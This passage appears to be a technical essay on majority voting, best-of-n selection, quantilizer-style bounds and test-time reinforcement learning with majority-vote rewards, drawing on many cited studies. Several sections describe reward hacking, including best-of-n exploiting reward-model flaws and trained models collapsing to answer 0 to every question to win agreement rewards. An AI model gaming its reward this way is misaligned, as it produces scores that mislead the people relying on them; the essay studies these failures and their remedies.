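Always returning 48 gives a KL divergence from the model of 1.32 bits, compared with 2 bits for always returning 36 and 9.97 bits for always returning an answer with a probability of 0.1%. Among rules that always give the same answer, returning the mode therefore departs least from the model. Rules that vary their answer can depart less, and returning a single sample has a KL divergence of zero.

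The same limit applies to whole responses. Suppose the user receives a random response from the samples that gave the winning answer. After a very large vote, each response that ends with the answer 48 is 2.5 times (1/0.40) as probable as before, and all other responses have disappeared. In general, no response becomes more than 1/p(mode) times as probable. This is also true of small votes, because voting never increases an answer's probability by a larger factor than the mode's.

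For best-of-n, papers often give the KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is only an upper bound. In the paper's example, a model gives two answers with equal probability and the scorer prefers one of them. The true divergence never exceeds one bit, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when every response is so rare that n samples almost never contain duplicates, as with long texts.

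For 64 samples, the formula gives 4.58 bits, more than three times the vote's 1.32, but best-of-64 does not always depart further from the model than a vote does. If a perfect verifier picks the answer to the bakery problem, best-of-n with many samples always returns 48, and the divergence between answer distributions is 1.32 bits, the same as for a vote. The divergences differ when the scorer scores a less common answer highest, or when it gives different scores to responses that share an answer.

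A larger KL divergence also doesn't necessarily mean more optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning, which trains the model to get higher scores, produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for similar changes in score. They warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between methods. Some changes increase the divergence without affecting the score, and a small, well-chosen change can alter behavior substantially. The comparison with best-of-n therefore shows how close a vote stays to the model, but not how safe the vote is.

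### The resemblance to quantilizers

Quantilizers are also meant to stay close to a trusted distribution. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed them in 2015 as a safer alternative to maximization. A q-quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% causes at most ten times the expected harm of the base distribution, even if the utility function ignores that harm. This is because no action becomes more than ten times as probable.

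If we rank responses by the popularity of their final answers, a vote over very many samples behaves like a quantilizer with q equal to the probability of the most common answer. In the running example, the top 40% are the responses whose final answer is 48. Suppose 2% of all responses contain dangerous advice somewhere in the reasoning. If the user receives a random response from the winning group, the chance that it contains such advice is at most 2.5 times as high, or 5%.

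The guarantee is weaker than a quantilizer's because nobody sets q in advance. If a model's answers are so scattered that the mode has a probability of 2%, the bound allows a fiftyfold increase in probability. Repetition weakens the guarantee further. Ten votes in a row, each with a factor of 2.5, could make a particular sequence of responses about 9,500 times as probable. According to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games.

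*When to use quantilization* explains why the largest increase in probability matters so much. If a rule makes one action much more likely, and that action happens to cause all the hidden harm, the loss can be very large. Rules that maximize utility minus a penalty for unusual actions also have this weakness, because they usually settle on one action. A vote settles on one answer too, and the increase in that answer's probability is limited only because the model already gives it often.

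The bound is relative to the model, so it doesn't protect against mistakes the model makes often. If the correct answer, 48, has a probability of 25% and a wrong answer, 36, has 40%, a large vote raises the chance of an error from 75% to nearly 100%, which is well within the bound.

### When more selection makes results worse

A flaw in a reward model can affect best-of-n much more than a flawed answer affects voting. Suppose a reward model judges answers to the bakery problem correctly, except that it gives its highest rating to an absurd answer that the language model produces 0.1% of the time. Best-of-n then returns the absurd answer whenever it is among the samples. With 64 samples, this happens with probability 1 − 0.999⁶⁴, or 6.2%. To win or tie a vote among 64 samples, the absurd answer would need at least as many votes as the answer 48, and the chance of that is less than one in a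 trillion.

| Samples | Best-of-n returns the absurd answer | Best-of-n is right | The vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 40% | 40% |
| 40 | 3.9% | 96% | 88% |
| 200 | 18% | 82% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37% | Almost 100% |

Best-of-n is most accurate with about 12 samples, at 98.6%. Adding samples up to that point mainly raises the chance that 48 is among them, but adding more after that mainly raises the chance that the absurd answer appears.

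The flawed scorer is still useful, because voting filters out rare answers whether they are absurd or correct. If 36 were the most common answer, at 40% of samples, and the correct answer, 48, made up only 25%, best-of-12 would be right about 96% of the time, while a very large vote would always be wrong.

Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall in real reward models. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, and used these proxies to select responses or to train the model that wrote them. As selection or training went further, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes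 a target.

For best-of-n, the gold reward closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training comparisons reduced the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) therefore studies how the permitted KL divergence should depend on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

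#### Why the true reward falls

Random errors in the scores do not fully explain the decline. If the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise that varies as much as the quality does, half of every gain in the score is a gain in quality, so more selection still improves quality. Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline must come from a different kind of noise or another cause.

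*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) offers one explanation, which applies to problems with right and wrong answers. Wrong responses may score lower on average, but if their scores vary more, the highest score among thousands of samples may belong to a wrong one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K rises and then falls, and attributes this to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on.

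In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under certain conditions on how the proxy relates to the selected responses, the true reward can change direction at most once as best-of-n draws more samples. Their method for finding the best number of samples requires some responses with known true rewards, so it depends on outside information.

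#### Repairs that favor common answers

Several proposed fixes make selection depend on how likely the model is to produce each response. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-n suffers from this problem when n is large, and proposes a more cautious selection method that does not get worse with more samples. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) shows that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal when success is measured by how often a judge prefers the selected response to an ordinary one. Best-of-n still fails when n is too large, so the paper adds a penalty for responses that are unlikely under the model.

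Voting takes this idea to its extreme by using the answer's probability as the entire score. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) combines voting with best-of-n. The method repeatedly resamples from the responses already drawn, records which answer best-of-n would choose each time, and returns the answer chosen most often. In the thought experiment, best-of-64 chooses 48 about 94% of the time and the absurd answer 6% of the time, so the method returns 48 if it estimates these frequencies well. In tests, it beat best-of-n in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, language model and reward model. It would not help if best-of-n chose a wrong answer most of the time, which happens in the thought experiment once best-of-n uses 693 or more samples.

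### What popularity can still amplify

Popularity is also a proxy for correctness, and a vote can optimize it too far. Khalaf and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the true reward while the proxy reward and the KL divergence continue to rise. A vote fits this definition on any question where the model's most likely answer is wrong. As the number of samples grows, the returned answer tends to be more popular and its distribution moves further from that of a single sample, but the answer eventually becomes less likely to be correct. In the earlier example, with a correct answer at 40% and a wrong one at 41%, accuracy first rises and then falls, as is typical of reward hacking.

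But the two proxies fail on different answers. Best-of-n can usually select a rare answer if the scorer overrates it, whereas a vote can usually select an answer only if it is already the model's most common one. Voting therefore amplifies widespread misconceptions, the model's usual misreadings of ambiguous questions, and preferences for certain option letters. It can make an error with a probability of 41% nearly certain, which is an increase by a factor of less than 2.5. Best-of-n can increase the probability of the absurd answer in the thought experiment by a factor of almost 1,000.

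Selecting responses by a score can lower accuracy even when the score is computed from the model alone. Huang, Block and colleagues also selected the response to which the model assigned the highest probability. In some cases accuracy fell as they drew more samples, partly because short responses tend to have higher probabilities and leave out useful reasoning. Voting generally improved accuracy more. It is less prone to this problem because it adds up the probabilities of all responses that reach an answer, long and short.

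### Effort and achieved power

More samples mean more computation, but not necessarily more optimization in Yudkowsky's sense. One commenter on his essay distinguishes the power of a process from the effort or pressure behind it. An observer can judge the power from the result, while the effort or pressure depends on how the search works. Another commenter describes an AI whose only goal is to stop a coin from landing heads. By Yudkowsky's measure, the AI can achieve at most about one bit of optimization, even if it destroys the coin and then builds a structure around a star to power endless checks that the coin is gone.

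A large vote is in a similar position. The next table gives the average power in the running example, with answers ranked by truth and one sample as the default. It uses the normal approximation for the chance that a vote returns 48.

| Samples | Chance of returning 48 | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.53 bits |
| 40 | 88% | 1.16 bits |
| 200 | 99.6% | 1.317 bits |
| No limit | 100% | 1.322 bits |

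Going from 200 samples to 20,000 takes a hundred times as much compute and adds about 0.005 bits. The limit is lower when the model is more consistent, and it is below one bit if the most likely answer has a probability above one half.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses "optimization pressure" for an adjustable setting that controls how far behavior can move from a baseline. It shows that a limited amount can be useful even when a capable agent that fully maximized the proxy would cause a catastrophe. In best-of-n, the number of samples often works like this setting, since each increase gives the scorer access to rarer responses. In majority voting, adding samples rarely changes the result once the most common answer wins reliably. Limiting the number of votes therefore saves computation but gives little protection against the model's common errors.

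### Estimation or weak selection

Some researchers would call voting estimation rather than optimization. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) classifies self-consistency as a special case of minimum Bayes risk decoding, with random samples standing in for the model's full distribution. Like a larger opinion poll, a larger vote gives a more precise estimate of the model's distribution over answers, but it does not change that distribution or search for anything beyond it. The Bayesian derivation in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, which treats the winning answer as an estimate of the mode, fits this view.

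*Rollout Roulette* (2025) similarly distinguishes search from inference in methods that use reward models. It argues that searching for the highest score exploits the reward model's mistakes, while sampling typical responses is more likely to find correct ones. Yudkowsky's essay also offers support, since he considers talk of optimization useful only when no better description is available. If a coin always lands heads, we can say so without attributing a goal to it, and we can likewise describe a vote completely by saying that it returns the most common answer.

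A vote estimates which option has the highest score and then returns that option, as any optimizer with noisy measurements does. If somebody could calculate every answer's probability exactly, the program would have nothing left to estimate, but it would still choose the answer with the highest value. Voting settles on a fixed result, but so does best-of-n over a finite set of answers, which settles on the one with the highest score. A process can also have a simple description and still be optimization. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one contributor counts a program that plays perfect checkers as an optimization process, although its play is completely deterministic.

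The case for calling voting weak selection is that the options and the score are explicit, and the procedure changes what the user receives, raising the frequency of 48 from 40% of cases to almost all of them. The best reply is that the score comes from the same model as the options, so the selection cannot find anything the model does not already favor. This fits the earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that varying the prompts raised coverage without consistently improving votes. On this view, calling voting optimization suggests a search for unexpected solutions, which voting never performs.

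That reply shows only that the selection is weak. "Weak selection for popularity" is the more informative description, because it identifies what the procedure amplifies and leaves open whether the result is correct. The estimation view is right about sample size. Beyond a certain point, more votes only confirm the same answer, whereas more samples in best-of-n can keep uncovering flaws in the scorer. The limit of 1/p(mode) applies to one round of voting with a fixed model. It does not limit the total change if developers train the model on the winning answers and repeat the process.

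## What happens when agreement becomes a training reward

A single vote leaves the model unchanged, so if it is asked the bakery question again, it will still answer 48 in 40% of samples and 36 in 25%. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which uses the results of votes to change these percentages. Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually rewards responses that match a known answer. This method instead rewards responses that match the majority answer, so a model can train on questions whose answers it hasn't been given, including the test questions themselves.

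### From votes to updates

Training repeats five steps:

1. Draw a group of samples for each question. Zuo and colleagues drew 64.
2. Take the most common final answer as the pseudo-label, which means treating it as if it were known to be correct.
3. Give each sample a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Adjust the model's parameters so that rewarded responses become more probable and the others less probable.
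5. Return to step 1 with the adjusted model, which produces new samples and possibly new pseudo-labels.

In step 4, the size of the adjustment depends on how a sample's reward compares with the group's average. If 48 wins the vote with four of ten samples, the average reward is 0.4, so each of those four scores 0.6 above average and each of the other six scores 0.4 below. GRPO, the algorithm Zuo and colleagues used, also divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives +1.22 and −0.82. If all ten samples agree, every difference is zero and the question has no effect on the model.

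Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that earlier methods also trained models on majority answers, but usually for only one or a few rounds. Repeating the loop many times takes a lot of computation. Zuo and colleagues made 10 passes through MATH-500 and 80 through the 30 problems of AIME 2024, drawing a total of 640 and 5,120 samples per problem, respectively. For a single set of questions, an ordinary vote takes far less computation.

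### Why the leading answer approaches 100%

A simplified version of the update shows where the loop leads. Suppose the vote is large enough for the mode to win every time, and each round doubles the odds of the winning answer against all the others. This is what happens if the update maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current model. By a formula that Huang and colleagues use in their work on sharpening, the new probabilities are then

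p_new(a) ∝ p(a) · exp(r(a)/β),

where r(a) is 1 for the winning answer and 0 for the rest. With β = 1.44, the exponential is 2 for the winner and 1 for every other answer.

| Rounds of training | Leading answer | Runner-up | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| 1 | 57.1% | 17.9% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 72.7% | 11.4% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 84.2% | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 95.5% | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 99.85% | 0.06% | 0.09% |

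If the correct answer, 48, is the most common, the accuracy of a single response rises from 40% to almost 100%. If 36 is the most common and 48 is second, accuracy falls from 25% to 0.06%. The calculation is the same in both cases because it doesn't use the correct answer.

Training a model with a reward for the most frequent answer among its samples drives the probability of its most probable answer to one. If that answer is wrong, the model becomes certain of it. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state this general result in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* and call it model collapse.

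When the loop is applied separately to each question, the model ends up giving the answer that a very large vote would have chosen. In the five-problem benchmark used earlier, the accuracy of a single response would rise from 27.4% to 40%, the modal hit rate, but coverage would fall from 80% to 40%. Before training, a good verifier could have found the correct answers to problems C and D among enough samples, even though they were in the minority, but the trained model almost never produces them.

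This is the kind of sharpening described earlier, in which a model learns to give the winning answer on its first attempt. Huang and colleagues stress that such training cannot create information the model lacks. The trained model depends only on the original model, the questions and random numbers, none of which contains information about whether 48 or 36 is correct. Training can, however, make existing knowledge easier to reach. A model may know how to solve a problem and still fail on most attempts, just as a person may recognize a good proof but be unable to produce one on demand. Huang and colleagues call this hidden knowledge, and prove that simple self-training extracts it only if the original model already gives good responses with reasonable probability.

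### Gains in accuracy

The first results were impressive. The table shows the accuracy of single responses before and after Zuo and colleagues trained each model on each benchmark's questions, without the answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
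| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% → 23.3% | 34.8% → 56.6% | 60.5% → 80.5% | 31.8% → 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The gains were large on mathematics and small on GPQA-Diamond, where one model got slightly worse. One would expect this if wrong answers to multiple-choice questions concentrate on a few options, so that the most common answer is correct less often.

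On AMC, single responses from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were more accurate than votes among 16 responses from the original model, by more than 20 percentage points. Some of the most common answers must therefore have changed from wrong to right, which the simplified calculation rules out. This is possible because the model uses the same parameters for every question. If the majority is right on many questions, training on them strengthens habits that also help elsewhere, such as finishing a calculation or checking a case. Wrong answers to different questions often have little in common, so their effects on the shared parameters partly cancel, an explanation that Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) attribute to Wilson and others in *The Race Is Decided Early!* Zuo and colleagues also found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark improved its results on others.

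Some of these habits may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, less than the 32.5% it solved at the second-hardest of five levels. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, it solved 71.2% of them in an average of 624 tokens. A model that does worse on easy problems than on hard ones is probably losing many points by rambling or failing to state its answer properly, and a vote can easily correct such faults.

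Gains were much smaller for models already tuned to follow instructions. In tests by Zhang, Yao and colleagues, the majority reward raised the MATH-500 accuracy of three such models by 1.8 to 4.2 points. Rewards based on the true answers did about equally well.

The gap between training with majority rewards and training with true ones varies widely between experiments. Zuo and colleagues found nearly identical learning curves on MATH-500. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a wide gap for Qwen2.5-7B, which reached 80.4% on MATH-500 with majority rewards and 90.8% with true ones. On AIME 2024, it reached 22.1% with majority rewards and 62.7% with true ones. In the true-reward runs, the model trained on the answers to the test itself, so those scores may include memorization and should count as an upper limit.

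#### Rewards that are right although the label is wrong

The method raised accuracy even on AIME 2024, where most pseudo-labels were wrong at first. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to what they call a "lucky hit". At the start of training, only 37% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pseudo-labels were correct, but 92% of rewards matched those the true answers would have given. The model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6% of responses. Most responses were wrong and differed from the wrong pseudo-label, so they correctly received a reward of zero.

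When the majority answer is wrong, samples with other wrong answers still get the right reward. This "lucky hit" explains less of the gains from training than it seems to. Suppose a wrong answer wins with 16% of the samples and the correct answer has 2%. The 82% with other wrong answers get the right reward, but only the winning wrong answer gets a positive one, so the update makes it more probable. Yang and colleagues see the lucky hit as a major reason why training converges quickly and then stops helping. In their experiment on AIME 2024, agreement rose much faster with majority rewards than with rewards based on the true answers, and soon reached its ceiling. Accuracy stopped improving at about the same time, around step 125. The more convincing explanation for the gains is that training on questions with correct majorities improves the model's answers to the rest.

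### Wrong answers that become permanent

Average accuracy can hide the fact that a model is getting worse at many problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Across three models and two benchmarks, 44.5% of problems were solvable at first and stayed so, 21.6% were solvable at first but got worse, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved.

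Training on agreement lowered accuracy on 53.8% of MATH-500 problems for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, which could reliably solve about three quarters of the problems before training. Llama's average accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, because the gains on problems it often solved outweighed the losses on the others. A single vote can produce the same pattern, as the GPQA results described earlier showed, but training makes the losses persist in the model.

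On the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting worse at or always getting wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes but almost none by the last third of training. Lin and colleagues use the term "extinction window" for the period in which the correct answer can still win. Llama rarely recovered on problems it had gotten worse at, because it can't be rewarded for a response it no longer produces.

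#### A race between two answers

The calculation above assumed that the mode wins every vote. Hwang and colleagues dropped that assumption and worked out which answer eventually wins when the top two start close together. With only eight samples per update, the runner-up often wins a vote by chance. The update then makes the runner-up more probable, and so more likely to win the next vote. A few early votes can therefore decide the outcome long before either answer's probability is close to 100%.

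If each answer has its own separate score, the probability that the runner-up wins in the end is approximately

1 − Φ(g / (σ√η)),

where g is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two starting probabilities, η is the step size of the updates, σ measures the accumulated noise of the votes, and Φ is the normal distribution function used earlier. In one simulation with ten options and two close leaders, the runner-up won 30% of the runs. By the formula, steps a quarter of the size would double the number inside Φ and reduce this to about 15%. Smaller steps make the original mode more likely to win, which is an advantage only if that answer is correct. If 36 leads narrowly and 48 is the runner-up, noise gives the correct answer a chance.

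In a real network, changing the parameters to make one answer less likely also changes the probabilities of the others. A matrix called the kernel describes by how much. As training makes the rare answers less likely, it also lowers the probability of whichever of the top two answers shares more with them, so the runner-up can win even without luck. A version of the formula that ignored this effect fitted the results only if Hwang and colleagues increased the step size at least twelvefold.

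They tested the theory by training three models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. A simulation that used only measurements taken before training predicted the winning answers better than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. They counted a question as decided once an answer reached 95%. In the runs continued for 300 steps, no other answer overtook the winner on any of 1,792 decided questions. The models answered with a single token and wrote no reasoning, so the formula may be less accurate for long solutions, where many different responses lead to the same answer.

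### Answering 0 to every question

In all these cases, the winning answer was already popular when training began, but longer training can produce a different failure. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority rewards on DAPO, a collection of 17,398 competition problems, and tested it on other problems. At first, accuracy rose as quickly as it did with rewards based on true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped and the model moved sharply away from its original behavior. By the end, the model wrote essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

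Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) recorded a clearer example in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, and its accuracy collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, the model was asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given strength. It correctly calculated that it needed 0.2 moles at 342 grams per mole, or 68.4 grams, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Every sample for these questions ended with 0, so all received the full reward. Zhang, Yao and colleagues had warned of this shortcut a year earlier.

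The shortcut earns a high reward because the reward depends only on whether the final answers match. In the running example, the average reward is about 0.40, the share of votes for the answer 48. A model that answers 0 to everything gets an average reward of 1 without solving anything. Shafayat and colleagues argue that training is especially likely to end this way when a constant answer is easier to learn than solving the problems. That may be why the collapse came so early on DAPO. With 16 problems per step, 600 steps cover little more than half of that collection. On an easier set of 12,000 MATH problems, the collapse came only after more than two full passes.

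Shafayat and colleagues penalized KL divergence from the original model, but with a coefficient of only 0.001. If a model answers 0 to a question 0.1% of the time, switching to always answering 0 produces a divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, in the final answers. The penalty is then about 0.007, against a gain of 0.60 in reward. A penalty strong enough to prevent this shortcut would also restrict useful changes.

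#### Two different failures

Reinforcing a wrong mode and answering 0 to everything both raise agreement without improving accuracy. Only answering 0 to everything games the measure, because the vote then carries no information about the question. When training turns a 40% preference for the wrong answer 36 into near certainty, the vote still reflects the original model's preference on that question. Many papers call both failures reward hacking.

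| | Reinforcing a wrong mode | Making agreement easy |
|---|---|---|
| Winning answer before training | Already common | Can be very rare |
| Winning answer across questions | Differs with the question | Nearly always the same |
| Reasoning | Usually leads to the wrong answer | May lead to a different, correct answer |
| Possible in a vote with a fixed model | Yes | No |

Agreement can be gamed only if the reward can change the model's answer distribution. In the running example, voting with fixed parameters raises an answer's probability by at most a factor of 2.5, while training can raise it from 0.1% to almost 100%, a factor of nearly 1,000. This can happen without any intent by the model. If the answer 0 happens to win a few votes on hard questions, the updates make it slightly more likely on all questions that share those parameters, and it then wins more votes. Zuo and colleagues had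 expected a reward derived from the model's own votes to reduce reward hacking. It does remove the errors of a separate reward model, but the model then determines both the answers and the standard for judging them.

### Remedies with and without outside information

Several methods try to limit the damage using only the samples. Lin and colleagues track how often the majority answer to each problem changes. While the majority changes often, they weaken the updates and give a small reward to strong minority answers. If one answer becomes dominant after this period, they skip many of the updates for that problem. This reduced the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Its average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 24.1% with ordinary majority rewards to 29.2%, and the two Qwen models gained two to three points.

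Other methods change which votes count. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to steer the model away from unlikely answers. Yang and colleagues discourage premature agreement by giving less weight to questions whose samples contain very few different answers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* also uses the reasoning, rewarding responses whose intermediate steps already point to their final answer. Its rewards stayed accurate for longer than majority rewards, but final accuracy on MATH-500 was only 0.2 to 0.4 points higher.

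These methods can slow a collapse, but they cannot reliably recognize a wrong answer that the model strongly prefers. *MS-TTRL* (2026) observes that most of them still depend on how often the model gives each answer. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, it is in general impossible to tell that the most common answer is wrong without outside information, so the paper's method only makes updates more cautious when a vote is close.

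Some remedies bring in outside information indirectly. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training when accuracy peaks on a small set of problems with known answers. Those answers never enter the reward, but they determine which version of the model to keep. Rahman and colleagues prepared Llama-3.2-3B for majority rewards by training it first on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions with correct final answers. The prepared model improved under majority rewards, while the standard instruction-tuned version had not. Training it on only the final solutions, without the reasoning, did not produce this improvement.

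Adding an external verifier changes the reward itself. Lin and colleagues mention methods that check answers with tools, such as running a program to repeat a calculation. JURY-RL uses the vote only to nominate an answer, which earns a reward if the proof checker Lean confirms it. A model that always answered 0 would then fail the check on nearly every question. If the wrong answer 36 wins the vote on the bakery problem, a correct check denies it the reward. For the model to learn that 48 is right, the system must also check answers that lost the vote. The formal version of a problem can misstate the original, as the programs discussed earlier can, and Lean does not check for that.
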